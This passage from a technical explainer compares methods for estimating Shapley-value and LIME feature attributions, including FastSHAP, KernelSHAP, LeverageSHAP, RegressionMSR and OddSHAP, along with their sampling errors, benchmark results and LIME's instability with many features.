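| Explaining 1,000 images with FastSHAP | 0.04 min | 0.04 min |
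| Explaining 1,000 images with KernelSHAP | 454 min | 1,090 min |

At these speeds, a trained explainer saves time overall once it has explained about 1,500 CIFAR-10 images or 135 Imagenette images. An analyst with only a few predictions to explain would finish sooner by sampling. Jethani and colleagues had no reference Shapley values for the images, and they left out the step that makes the attributions sum to the correct total.

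### Vision transformers and noisy training targets

*Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (Covert, Kim and Lee, 2022) adapted the method to transformers that read an image as 196 patches. The trained explainer was about as accurate as KernelSHAP was when it used 120,000 model evaluations per image, nearly 50 times the default number. Training on two graphics cards took about 19 hours for Imagenette and 60 hours for a set of medical X-rays.

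Training the Imagenette explainer took about 30 million masked inputs (9,469 images, with 32 coalitions per image in each of 100 passes through the data). KernelSHAP would need the same number to explain about 250 images at the same accuracy.

Covert and colleagues also proved that the average distance from the true Shapley values is at most

√(2H · (L − L*))

where L is the explainer's expected error under the training objective, L* is the error that perfect attributions would leave, and H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(d − 1). For 196 patches, H is about 5.9. Analysts do not normally know L*, and the bound covers the average over the data, so it gives no guarantee for a particular image.

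A simpler approach is to train on rough estimates of the attributions. *Stochastic Amortization* (Covert, Kim and colleagues, 2024) ran KernelSHAP briefly on each image and trained a network to predict the results. Random errors in these estimates largely cancel out across images, so the network's predictions were more accurate than the estimates it was trained on. With the same amount of computation, the network was more accurate than separate KernelSHAP runs for datasets of 250 to 10,000 images and about as accurate as FastSHAP. The method also improved LIME estimates, though LIME was harder to learn because the scale of its scores varies between inputs.

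Systematic errors do not cancel out. When the training targets came from a biased estimator, the network learned the bias and its attributions were poor.

### Time series

*Unifying Prediction and Explanation in Time-Series Transformers via Shapley-based Pretraining* (Cheng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) presents ShapTST, a time-series transformer with a built-in explainer. One output gives the prediction and another gives the attributions. During training, ShapTST masks whole time steps, whole variables, or single variables at single time steps, and it applies FastSHAP's objective to all three kinds of mask. Neighbouring time steps can share a mask.

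Cheng and colleagues compared ShapTST with TimeSHAP, a sampling method for sequences, on four sensor datasets. ShapTST produced explanations 3.5 to 4.7 times faster, a far smaller gain than FastSHAP's on images. They also measured how closely the attributions tracked changes in the output when parts of the input were removed. ShapTST scored 0.688 against TimeSHAP's 0.650 on one dataset, and the two were within 0.01 of each other on the other three. The paper doesn't report the error against exact Shapley values. It also omits the training time, so readers can't tell how many explanations it would take for the time saved to exceed the time added by training. ShapTST requires the predictive model to be trained in a particular way, so a model already in service would have to be retrained.

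Two projects address other limits of trained explainers. *GRAIL (2026)* fills masked regions of a time series with generated values instead of zeros, so the altered series looks more realistic. *OperatorSHAP (2026)* explains networks whose input is a function measured on a grid. Its explainer trains on several grid resolutions, so it isn't tied to a fixed number of features.

### Errors that repeat

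When KernelSHAP's budget is too small, two runs on the same input often give different attributions, so an analyst can detect the problem by rerunning it. A trained explainer gives exactly the same output each time, whether it is right or wrong, so rerunning it doesn't reveal errors. Checking that the attributions add up to the correct total doesn't reveal them either, because FastSHAP's correction makes the total right even when the individual scores are wrong. If the true values are 2, 0.5 and 0.5, an explainer that outputs 0.5, 2 and 0.5 passes the check because both sets sum to 3.

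Jethani and colleagues proved that a flexible enough network with enough data can learn the exact Shapley values, but only for inputs from the distribution it trained on. An explainer trained on photographs will still return 196 scores for an X-ray, with no sign that the input is unfamiliar. Retraining the underlying model can also make the scores unreliable, because the explainer will estimate Shapley values for the previous version until it is retrained too.

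## Sampling error in SHAP estimates

When no exact algorithm suits the model and training an explainer isn't worthwhile, KernelSHAP and similar methods estimate Shapley values from a random sample of coalitions, so each run gives somewhat different attributions. How much they differ depends on how many coalitions the software draws, which ones, and how it combines the model's outputs.

### Averaging over random orders

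Permutation sampling adds the features back one at a time in random orders and averages each feature's contributions. Every order begins with the empty coalition and ends with the full one, so each order after the first needs only d − 1 new evaluations of the value function, where d is the number of features. For 1,000 features, 100 orders take about 100,000 evaluations, or about ten million model runs if the value function averages over 100 background rows.

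The standard error of an estimate is its typical distance from the true value. For permutation sampling it is

s/√m

where m is here the number of orders, not the number of masks, and s is the standard deviation of the feature's contribution from one order to another. Because of the square root, halving the error takes four times as many orders. With 1,000 features, that means going from 100,000 evaluations to 400,000. Cutting the error to a tenth would take ten million.

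In the first section's model, 2x₁ + x₂x₃, feature 1 adds 2 in every order, so s is 0 and a single order gives its exact Shapley value. Feature 2 adds 1 if feature 3 is already present and 0 otherwise, and the two cases are equally likely, so s is 0.5. With 100 orders, the standard error for feature 2 is 0.05, and two runs could easily give 0.46 and 0.55 when the true value is 0.5. The sampling error comes entirely from the interaction between features 2 and 3.

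As with a trained explainer, checking the total does not reveal the error, because whenever the estimate for feature 2 is 0.46, the estimate for feature 3 is 0.54, and the two still add up to 1.

Small errors can still change a ranking. Suppose two features have Shapley values of 0.012 and 0.010, and s is 0.05 for both. With 100 orders, each estimate has a standard error of 0.005, more than twice the gap between them. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, about 39% of runs put the two features in the wrong order. With 5,000 orders, about 2% do, but using that many orders requires five million evaluations for 1,000 features.

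An analyst may also want all the attributions to be accurate at once. As calculated in an earlier section, about 3,000 orders put one feature's estimate within 0.05 of its true value with 95% probability, if the output lies between 0 and 1. *Dynamic Coalition Formation Under Capacity Constraints* (2026), a game-theory paper, extends this kind of guarantee to every player by dividing the allowed failure probability by the number of players. This raises the requirement to about 8,500 orders for 1,000 features and 10,900 for 20,000. The number of orders grows slowly, but each order takes about one evaluation per feature, so the totals are about 8.5 million and 217 million evaluations.

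### KernelSHAP's regression

In permutation sampling, each evaluation helps to estimate at most two attributions, those of the feature that has just entered and the one that enters next. KernelSHAP uses every evaluation to estimate all d of them. It looks for the attributions that best predict the value function when one simply adds up the scores of the features present. Over all coalitions except the empty and full ones, it minimises

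Σ w(|S|) · (v(S) − v(no features) − sum of φᵢ over the features i in S)²

subject to the condition that all d attributions sum to v(all features) − v(no features). The weight, or kernel, for a coalition of s features is

w(s) = 1/(C(d, s) · s · (d − s))

where C(d, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. Charnes and colleagues proved in 1988 that the solution is the set of Shapley values. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, give a modern proof.

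The reason is easiest to see from the difference between two attributions. Solving the minimisation gives

φᵢ = c + d · Σ w(|S|) · v(S)

where the sum runs over the coalitions that contain feature i, apart from the full one, and c is the same for every feature. Coalitions that contain both i and j cancel out of φᵢ − φⱼ. What remains are comparisons between v(S ∪ {i}) and v(S ∪ {j}), where S contains neither feature. If S has s features, the regression gives this comparison the weight d · w(s + 1), which equals s!(d − s − 2)!/(d − 1)!. Subtracting one Shapley formula from the other produces exactly the same weight. The regression's attributions therefore differ from one another by the same amounts as the Shapley values do, and they have the same total, so they must be equal.

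In the three-feature model, every coalition of one or two features has weight 1/6, so d · w is 1/2. The coalitions that contain feature 1 have values 2, 2 and 2, and their sum multiplied by 1/2 is 3. The coalitions that contain feature 2 have values 0, 2 and 1, which gives 1.5, and feature 3 also gets 1.5. These results add up to 6, but the attributions must add up to 3. The constant c, which is added to each result, is therefore −1, and the attributions are 2, 0.5 and 0.5.

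This calculation uses every coalition. In practice, KernelSHAP samples coalitions with probabilities that follow the kernel and fits the regression to that sample alone. If the value function is additive, the regression still gives exact SHAP values once the sample is large enough to determine the slopes. Otherwise, the non-additive part of each output acts as noise in the fit, so the estimates vary from sample to sample.

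### When coalitions barely outnumber features

The SHAP values for d features must add up to a fixed total, which gives one equation, so the sample has to provide at least d − 1 other independent equations. If it provides only that many or slightly more, the solution is unique but can vary greatly between samples.

There are at most half as many distinct equations as masks, because the SHAP library draws coalitions in pairs, each with its complement (the coalition of all the other features). The attributions inside and outside a coalition must add up to the fixed total, so both members of a pair constrain the attributions in the same way. The default budget of 2d + 2,048 masks therefore supplies at most d + 1,024 equations for d − 1 unknowns. This is a surplus of at most 1,025 equations for any number of features, so the maximum number of equations per unknown falls from about 55 at 20 features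 to 1.1 at 10,000.

In textbook regression with normally distributed inputs, the error of each slope depends on the noise and on how many more equations there are than unknowns. By this rule of thumb, the default number of samples keeps the error of each attribution roughly constant as features are added, if the noise stays the same. But attributions usually shrink as more features share the same total, so the same error is larger relative to their size.

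Most users see only some of these slopes, because the library first selects features with Lasso, which sets small slopes to zero. Since version 0.47.0, the library has kept ten features by default. Older versions chose the number with AIC, a statistical criterion that penalises extra terms, if the sample covered less than 20% of the coalitions, and otherwise kept every feature.

A default explanation of 1,000 features therefore has at most ten nonzero attributions, which still sum to the whole difference between the prediction and the baseline output. If all 1,000 features contribute 0.001 each, the ten selected get 0.1 on average, a hundred times their Shapley values. When several features are nearly tied for tenth place, one may get a sizeable score in one run and zero in the next. An analyst who wants a score for every feature can set the number of selected features to d, but the fit is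 then noisy.

### Pairing each coalition with its complement

Pairing costs half of the equations, yet it usually makes the estimates much more accurate. In *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, Fumagalli and colleagues explain why. They split the value function into two parts. With Sᶜ for the complement of S,

odd part: (v(S) − v(Sᶜ))/2

even part: (v(S) + v(Sᶜ))/2

The value function can be split into an even part, which has the same value for a coalition and its complement, and an odd part, which changes sign between them. Only the odd part affects the Shapley values.

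The proof compares the coefficients of v(S) and v(Sᶜ) in the Shapley formula for feature i. If S contains i and has s features, v(S) has coefficient (s − 1)!(d − s)!/d!. The complement Sᶜ has d − s features and lacks i, so v(Sᶜ) has the same coefficient with a minus sign. The Shapley value therefore depends only on the differences v(S) − v(Sᶜ), which are all zero for the even part of v.

A game with two features that is worth 1 only when both are present makes this concrete.

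| Coalition | v(S) | Odd part | Even part |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| {1} | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {2} | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {1, 2} | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In the odd part, each feature adds 1/2 whether it comes first or second, so its Shapley value there is 1/2. In the even part, each feature adds −1/2 if it comes first and 1/2 if it comes second, so its Shapley value there is zero. All the sampling error in this game therefore comes from the even part.

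The odd part of this game is also additive, so a linear regression fits it perfectly. The same is true of any model whose interactions involve at most two features. Mayer and Wüthrich proved in 2025 that KernelSHAP with paired sampling gives exact values for such models once it has enough equations. Interactions among three or more features still cause error.

In Musco and Witter's tests, pairing reduced the squared error of their estimator by a factor of roughly four or more at every sample size. But pairing does not help if v(Sᶜ) always equals −v(S), because the second evaluation in each pair then adds no information and half of the evaluations are wasted.

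In *Adalina*, Li, Yu and Low (2026) worked out exactly when pairing helps unbiased KernelSHAP, a variant that replaces the regression with a weighted average of the sampled outputs. Pairing lowers its mean squared error whenever the outputs for a coalition and its complement have a positive product on average. Outputs that never change sign, such as probabilities, meet this condition. Pairing made the estimates worse for some models whose outputs took both signs.

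### LeverageSHAP draws different coalition sizes

KernelSHAP's weighting means that it samples very small and very large coalitions most often. With d = 100 features, about a fifth of its draws have either one feature present or one feature missing. LeverageSHAP, Musco and Witter's method, chooses every size from 1 to d − 1 with equal probability, so these two sizes account for 2% of the draws. It then picks a coalition of the chosen size at random and adjusts the regression weights to compensate for the changed sampling probabilities.

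The method takes its name from leverage scores, which measure how strongly each row of a regression can influence the fit. Computing them normally requires the whole data table, which here has 2^d − 2 rows. But Musco and Witter proved that the score of a coalition of size s is 1/C(d, s). The scores of all coalitions of a given size therefore add up to 1, so the method gives each size the same probability.

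The LeverageSHAP paper compared three versions of the regression on eight datasets, using ten model evaluations per feature. It measured error as the summed squared error divided by the summed squares of the true attributions, which makes results comparable across datasets. On Communities, the dataset with the largest errors, the average was 0.118 for plain KernelSHAP, 0.023 for the SHAP library's version and 0.014 for LeverageSHAP. Taking square roots, the typical error was about 34%, 15% and 12% of the overall size of the attributions. Plain KernelSHAP did not pair each sampled coalition with its complement, and it could draw the same coalition twice. The library fixes both problems, which reduced the error more than LeverageSHAP's further change to how often each coalition size is sampled.

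LeverageSHAP adds almost no computation and also comes with a guarantee. A budget that grows roughly like d · log d is enough to bring the regression's squared error, measured over all coalitions, close to the lowest that any linear fit can reach. For the attributions themselves, the bound is

sum of squared errors ≤ ε · γ · sum of squared true attributions

Here ε falls as the budget grows, and γ measures how much of the value function a linear fit misses relative to how much it captures. If γ rises from 0.25 to 4, keeping the same error bound requires an ε one sixteenth as large, and eventually about sixteen times as many evaluations. LeverageSHAP was the most accurate method in these 2024 tests. Later estimators reduce the error further by modelling what a linear fit misses.

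### Correcting a surrogate

Shapley values are additive across functions, so if v is the sum of f and a remainder, its Shapley values are those of f plus those of the remainder. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) uses this property to combine a surrogate with random sampling. The method, RegressionMSR, fits a surrogate f to the sampled coalitions and computes its Shapley values exactly. It then estimates the Shapley values of v − f from the same kind of sample and adds them as a correction.

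The method estimates the correction as a weighted average of the sampled remainders, where each weight is the coefficient from the Shapley formula divided by the probability of drawing that coalition. Every sample contributes to the estimate for every feature. Averaging v directly would be noisy because the variance would depend on its squared outputs. The method averages v − f instead, so the variance depends on the surrogate's squared errors and a good surrogate leaves little noise.

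The surrogate can be any model whose exact Shapley values can be computed quickly. With a linear surrogate, the method is equivalent to LeverageSHAP if it uses the same samples for both steps. An ensemble of boosted trees can also represent interactions, and TreeSHAP-like algorithms can compute its Shapley values exactly. In tests on eight datasets, the tree version had errors up to 11 times lower than permutation sampling, 6.5 times lower than KernelSHAP and 3.4 times lower than LeverageSHAP.

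Trees fit their training samples closely, so the remainders are smaller on those samples than elsewhere, and the correction comes out too small. Witter and colleagues avoid this with cross-fitting. They divide the sample into parts, train each surrogate without one part, and use that part for its correction. The estimates are then unbiased, meaning their errors average to zero over many runs.

RegressionMSR has to train a surrogate model for every prediction, and tree-based surrogates need enough samples to learn from. With few model evaluations, the tree-based version was less accurate than KernelSHAP. ProxySPEX, a related method that omits RegressionMSR's correction, was more accurate than KernelSHAP with up to about five evaluations per feature, but not with moderate or larger numbers of evaluations.

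### Adding interactions to the regression

*PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) keeps KernelSHAP's regression but adds terms for groups of features. A term for features 2 and 3, for example, counts only when both are present. The paper proves that the Shapley values can be recovered from the fitted coefficients by splitting each group's coefficient equally among its features. In the three-feature model, the fitted coefficients are 2 for feature 1 and 1 for the pair {2, 3}, so features 2 and 3 get 0.5 each.

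The number of groups grows quickly, with 60 features forming 1,770 pairs and 34,220 triples. PolySHAP needs more samples than terms, and the time to solve the regression grows with the square of the number of terms. With 60 or more features, Fumagalli, Witter and Musco could add only a small fraction of the triples, and the gains were modest.

Paired KernelSHAP, which samples each subset of features together with its complement, provably gives exactly the same estimates as a paired regression with every two-feature term, as long as the sample is large enough to fit those terms. It gets the benefit of these terms without fitting them, so it needs far fewer samples to run. A larger regression improves the estimates only if it also includes terms for three or more features.

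OddSHAP, the method in Fumagalli and colleagues' paper on odd and even parts, describes interactions with Fourier terms. The term for a group of features T equals 1 when a coalition contains an even number of T's members and −1 when it contains an odd number. Replacing the coalition with its complement changes the term's sign only if T has an odd number of members. Terms for groups with an even number of features therefore belong to the even part. OddSHAP omits these unnecessary terms and selects among the rest.

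The method has four steps.

1. Draw coalitions in complementary pairs and evaluate them.
2. Fit boosted trees to the results and use ProxySPEX to find the strongest interactions among odd numbers of features.
3. Fit a regression with one term for each feature and one for each selected interaction. By default, the total number of terms is a tenth of the sampling budget.
4. Compute the Shapley values from the coefficients. Each term's coefficient, multiplied by −2, is shared equally among the features in its group.

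In the two-feature game, the single-feature terms each have a coefficient of −1/4, which gives each feature the correct value of 1/2. The pair's term has a coefficient of 1/4, but OddSHAP never has to estimate it because it is even.

With 10,000 evaluations, the extra interaction terms reduced the squared error to at most 1/6 of LeverageSHAP's on every dataset that Fumagalli and colleagues plotted, and to 1/62 on one of them. Adding too many interactions made the estimates worse again because the regression began to fit noise.

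OddSHAP's advantage depends on a fairly large budget. With fewer than ten evaluations per feature, it skips the regression and returns the trees' Shapley values without the correction that RegressionMSR would add. KernelSHAP's default of 4,048 masks for 1,000 features is below this threshold. At large budgets, the regression becomes slow because its running time grows with the cube of the budget. By the paper's formula, the regression takes about 7 × 10⁹ steps for 11,000 evaluations and about 5 × 10¹² for 100,000. Fumagalli and colleagues recommend capping the number of interactions in such cases.

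### How budgets must grow with the number of features

Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, showed that many of these estimators follow the same approximate rule:

mean squared error ≈ V/m

Here m is again the number of sampled coalitions, and the error is summed over all the estimated attributions. V is a variance that depends on how the estimator draws coalitions and how closely its surrogate matches the value function. KernelSHAP's surrogate is the best linear fit. For a fixed d, the rule becomes exact as m approaches infinity, but in practice m may be only a modest multiple of d.

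Liu and colleagues proved that the rule remains accurate when m grows like d · log²d for LeverageSHAP or d · log⁴d for KernelSHAP, assuming that the outputs stay within fixed limits and V grows in proportion to d. Going from 100 to 1,000 features raises the sufficient budget about 22-fold for LeverageSHAP and 51-fold for KernelSHAP. Because the bounds concern only the accuracy of the rule, an estimator can meet them and still have a large error in its attributions if V is large.

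The paper also proposes an estimator, EASE, that plans its sampling with the rule. EASE uses some of its evaluations for a pilot sample, chooses the coalition probabilities that should make V small, and then draws a new sample with them. In the paper's tests, EASE had lower errors than existing estimators with the same number of evaluations.

Adalina comes with a bound on the attributions themselves. Its error measure is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared errors over all features. To keep this distance below ε with probability 1 − δ, it needs a number of evaluations proportional to

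(d/ε²) · log(1/δ)

if the outputs stay within fixed limits. Li and colleagues' bounds for two versions of unbiased KernelSHAP, one with the original kernel probabilities and one with those of LeverageSHAP, contain an additional factor of log d. A third version draws size s with probability proportional to 1/√(s(d − s)), a compromise between the two, and avoids the factor. Adalina uses the same compromise.

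Adalina also subtracts the running average of the outputs before it combines them. Adding a constant to the value function doesn't change any Shapley value, but it can make the estimates noisier. If the outputs average 0.9 and have a standard deviation of 0.05, subtracting the average reduces the main term in the error formula by a factor of 325. The algorithm stores only a few lists of d numbers, and Li and colleagues ran it with up to 3,072 features. Adalina performed well for related kinds of attribution, but unbiased KernelSHAP was sometimes much more accurate for Shapley values.

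The number of evaluations given by the formula grows in proportion to d, but the constant is large. For 1,000 features and outputs between −1 and 1, the formula gives about 156 million evaluations to keep the distance below 0.1 with 95% probability. This figure covers the worst case, in which outputs jump between the two extremes from one coalition to the next, and most trained models are much smoother.

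The budget grows in proportion to d only if ε stays fixed, and a fixed ε may not be accurate enough. A distance of 0.1, spread evenly over 1,000 features, is an error of about 0.003 per feature. If the features share an output of 1 equally, each attribution is only 0.001. To keep the error at a fixed percentage of such attributions, ε must shrink in proportion to 1/√d, and the budget in the formula then grows with d².

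### Measured errors on eight datasets

Fumagalli and colleagues compared the estimators at budgets of about 100 evaluations per feature. They explained 30 predictions for each dataset and measured the mean squared error against the true Shapley values. They obtained the true values by evaluating every coalition for DistilBERT, a language model that classifies film reviews, and ViT16, an image model whose input they divided into 16 regions. For the other six models, which are boosted trees, they computed exact values using TreeSHAP with 50 background rows.

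| Dataset | Features | Evaluations | Permutation sampling | LeverageSHAP | RegressionMSR | OddSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 14 | 1,440 | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Estate | 15 | 1,722 | 5.3 × 10⁻³ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| ViT16 | 16 | 1,705 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Cancer | 30 | 2,281 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
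| IL60 (synthetic) | 60 | 5,521 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| CG60 (synthetic) | 60 | 5,521 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| NHANES | 79 | 5,864 | 3.5 × 10⁻³ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Crime | 101 | 11,126 | 2.7 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.13 |

Errors are comparable only within the same row, because the mean squared error depends on the units of the model's output. Multiplying every output by 10 multiplies the error by 100. The large errors for Crime therefore don't mean that its 101 features made the estimates thousands of times worse than those for IL60.

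On Crime, OddSHAP's squared error is about a twentieth of permutation sampling's. The squared error of permutation sampling is inversely proportional to the number of evaluations, so permutation sampling would need about 230,000 evaluations to match the accuracy OddSHAP reaches with 11,126. In the units of the model's output, the typical error per attribution is about 1.6 for permutation sampling and 0.36 for OddSHAP. Two runs of permutation sampling on the same prediction would typically differ by about 2.3 per attribution, because both runs contribute errors.

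A few difficult predictions raise these averages. The median squared error on Crime was 1.2 for permutation sampling, 0.27 for LeverageSHAP, 0.36 for RegressionMSR and 0.084 for OddSHAP. Therefore, LeverageSHAP was more accurate than RegressionMSR on a typical prediction, although its average error was higher.

An unbiased estimator can still be inaccurate. Unbiased KernelSHAP had an average error of 36 on the Crime dataset, 13 times that of permutation sampling. RegressionMSR was less accurate than permutation sampling on the Cancer dataset, which suggests that its trees didn't fit that dataset's value function well.

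Six of the eight models are tree ensembles, which may favour estimators that use trees as surrogates. On the two neural networks, OddSHAP came second to RegressionMSR, and LeverageSHAP's error was only 1.7 and 2.7 times as large as OddSHAP's. PolySHAP with three-feature terms had about a thousandth of LeverageSHAP's error on Estate, but slightly more error than LeverageSHAP on both neural networks.

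The benchmark also included a 2025 method by Zhou and colleagues that evaluates a planned set of coalitions and assumes that interactions among five or more features are zero. It had the lowest error on Cancer, at 6.4 × 10⁻⁷. On DistilBERT, where interactions among larger groups of features matter, its error was 1.6 × 10⁻³, more than twice that of permutation sampling. The number of evaluations grows with d², so the method becomes impractical for inputs with many features.

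## Why LIME varies from run to run, and more so with many features

LIME fits its linear surrogate to a new random sample of masks on every run. Interactions that the surrogate can't represent act as noise in the fit, so the scores vary with the sample. KernelSHAP's scores vary for the same basic reason.

Let r be the standard deviation of this noise. If each feature stays with probability one half and all masks count equally, the standard error of a slope is roughly

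2r/√(m − d)

where m is the number of masks and d the number of features. Take an image, LIME's default of 1,000 masks, and r = 0.1. The standard error is about 0.007 with 100 regions and 0.009 with 500. That increase is small, but if the regions share an output of 1 equally, the average slope falls from 0.01 to 0.002. The error therefore rises from two-thirds of a typical slope to more than four times its size.

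This formula ignores LIME's closeness weights, which can go wrong in two opposite ways when there are many features.

### When all the weights are alike

LIME is meant to describe the model near one input, so it weights each sampled mask by exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the mask's distance from the input. With Euclidean distance between masks, D² is the number of removed features. If each of the d features is kept independently with probability one half, D² has a mean of d/2 and a standard deviation of √d/2. The mean grows faster than the standard deviation, so with many features all the masks lie at nearly the same distance from the input.

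With 16 features, a typical mask removes 8, give or take 2, and a sample of 5,000 masks usually contains one or two that remove at most one feature. With 10,000 features, practically all of the 5,000 masks remove between 4,800 and 5,200 features, and none is close to the input.

If the kernel width grows with the number of features d, as σ = 0.75√d, the weights cluster around 0.41 for any d. Their relative spread (standard deviation divided by mean) is about 0.89/√d, which is 0.22 for 16 features and 0.009 for 10,000. With 10,000 features, the weighted regression is therefore almost the same as an unweighted one.

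Moving the weights into the sampling shows how much locality is lost. Each mask's weight is a product with one factor for each removed feature, so weighting the masks is equivalent to drawing masks that keep each feature slightly more often and then counting them all equally. At this width, the masks keep an average of 0.44 more features, however many features there are. With 10,000 features, LIME's local explanation describes inputs that keep an average of 5,000.44 features, compared with 5,000 without the weighting.

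Weighting all masks equally adds no sampling noise and makes full use of every mask, but the result describes the model's average behaviour over heavily altered inputs.

### When the weights are tiny or very unequal

A fixed width can shrink LIME's slopes towards zero when there are many features. With σ = 5 and 400 features, a typical mask gets a weight of e⁻⁸, or about 0.0003. Shrinking every weight by the same factor wouldn't change an ordinary least squares fit, but LIME normally uses ridge regression, and the ridge penalty doesn't shrink with the weights. With 5,000 masks, the weights add up to about 1.8, and the usual penalty of 1 reduces the slopes to about 31% of their unpenalised size. With 1,000 masks, the slopes fall to about 8%.

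These 400-feature weights are tiny but still fairly similar to one another. A few masks dominate only when the weights are also very unequal. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted samples that would carry about as much information:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

With a kernel width of σ = 5 and 400 features, the effective sample size is still about 85% of the number of masks. With 10,000 features it is about 2%, so 5,000 masks are equivalent to about 90 equally weighted ones. A narrower kernel causes the same problem with far fewer features. With σ = 1 and 20 features, 1,000 masks have an effective sample size of about 21, which is no more than the number of unknowns in the regression.

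### The library's default widths

The LIME library uses different distances and kernel widths for different kinds of input. Its code for tabular data, as quoted in Snyk's *How to use lime*, sets the width to 0.75√d and takes the square root of the kernel, so the weight is exp(−D²/(2σ²)). For text, LIME's documentation gives cosine distance and a width of 25, which is equivalent to 0.25 for unscaled distances because the code multiplies cosine distances by 100. Garreau and Mardaoui and *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024) both report cosine distance and a width of 0.25 for images.

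The cosine distance between a mask and the complete input is 1 − √(1 − t), where t is the share of features removed. The weight therefore depends on that share, and adding features doesn't by itself make it tiny. The table applies these formulas to the default sampling.

| Input | Default masks | Distance and width | Typical weight | Relative spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | each feature keeps its range with probability 1/4 | Euclidean, 0.75√d | 0.51 | 0.38/√d |
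| Images | each region stays with probability 1/2 | cosine, 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.7/√d |
| Texts | number of deleted words drawn first | cosine × 100, 25 | 0.98 with 10% of words deleted, 0.02 with 90% | does not shrink |

With default settings, tables and images with many features lose locality, but they don't have the tiny weights of the fixed-width example. The same applies to sequences, which the library flattens into a table with one column for each variable at each time step. Texts largely avoid both problems because the number of deleted words varies widely. A sample for a 1,000-word text includes some versions with 20 words missing and others with 900 missing. In experiments with linear models, Mardaoui and Garreau found that their predictions of LIME's scores also seemed to hold for texts with a larger number of distinct words.

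Analysts who copy a width from a research paper should check it against the code. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* gives the default for tables as √(0.75d), and an earlier paper by Garreau and von Luxburg, *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), gives it as 0.75d. For 100 features, the library's formula gives 7.5, while the papers' formulas give 8.7 and 75.

### What the scores settle on

In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg derived the scores LIME would give for tabular data with unlimited samples. They assumed numeric features, no ridge penalty and a model with bounded outputs. Under these conditions, scores from repeated runs cluster around fixed values, more tightly as the sample grows.

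With a very wide kernel, their formula for a feature's score simplifies to

average output when the feature is in its own range − average output when it is in another range

Both averages cover samples spread over the whole table. The score for "income between 30,000 and 45,000" would therefore be the same for every loan applicant in that range, whatever their age or debts. At the library's default width, the scores approach this limit as the number of features grows.

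Garreau and von Luxburg also derived a number of samples that guarantees scores close to the limit. With four ranges per feature, their formula contains the factor 1/c^(4d), where

c = 1/4 + 3/4 · e^(−1/(2σ²))

This factor stays bounded if σ grows in proportion to √d, but if σ stays at 1, each additional feature multiplies it by about four. The guarantee is far too conservative for choosing a sample size. Even at the default width, it requires more than 10¹⁶ samples for ten features, yet in the paper's experiments with linear models of 10 and 20 features, 5,000 samples gave average scores that matched the predictions.

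In a similar test, with 100 runs of 5,000 samples each, a ridge penalty of 1 gave much the same scores as no penalty. A penalty of 1,000 shrank the scores towards zero.

As the kernel narrows, all the scores in the theoretical limit approach zero. At intermediate widths, a score can change sign, as one did for a model trained on wine data. Garreau and von Luxburg recommend wide kernels for this reason and consider the default satisfactory. Wide kernels make sense for stability, but they lose much of the locality LIME was designed to provide.

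A stable score can still be misleading. One of the paper's examples is a linear model with 10 features whose training values are spread evenly between −10 and 10. For a linear model, LIME's score for a feature is its coefficient times the average gap between the mean of the range containing the input and the means of the other ranges. If the feature's values are split into four ranges, an input in the third has a range mean of 2.5. The gaps to the other means of −7.5, −2.5 and 7.5 are 10, 5 and −5, which average 3.3, so the score is 3.3 times the coefficient. With five ranges, an input in the middle one has a range mean of 0, and the gaps cancel out, so the score is zero however large the coefficient is. The paper's 100 repeated runs gave scores near zero for all ten features, and more samples would have brought them even closer to zero.

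### A credit model with 100 variables

The shrinking differences between distances are an example of a general result from Beyer and colleagues (1999). Under broad conditions, the distance from a point to its nearest neighbour approaches the distance to its farthest one as dimensions are added. Visani, Bagli and colleagues applied this result to LIME in *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020). They point out that LIME computes its weights before it selects features, so all the variables are used to calculate the distance even if the explanation lists only a few.

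Visani and colleagues give the example of a boosted-tree model that predicts whether borrowers will repay, trained on pooled data from Italian financial institutions. The model performed well with 100 variables, but LIME gave many of them low scores, almost all of similar size. The researchers concluded that LIME could not separate relevant from irrelevant variables, and they advise analysts to reduce the number of variables before training the model.

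Similar weights can't fully explain the failure in this example. An unweighted regression can still find the variables with large average effects, and Garreau and von Luxburg proved that features the model ignores get a score of zero, apart from sampling noise. The model may have depended a little on each of many variables, or sampling noise may have hidden the differences between their effects. Visani and colleagues didn't vary the kernel width or the number of samples for this model, which would have helped separate these causes.

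The main experiment used the 20 most important variables and consisted of ten LIME runs on one borrower, with seven variables in each explanation. According to the paper's two new stability indices, the explanations were consistent with one choice of kernel width and ridge penalty but conflicted with another. Running LIME ten times and calculating the indices took 10 to 12 seconds on a laptop, so an analyst can easily do this check.

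### More samples, or no random samples

*S-LIME*, which Zhou, Hooker and Wang introduced in 2021, adjusts the number of samples as it runs. It adds features to the explanation one at a time, starting with the one most strongly correlated with the output. Before each addition, it uses a statistical test to compare the two best candidates. If sampling noise could explain the gap between them, S-LIME draws more samples and tests again.

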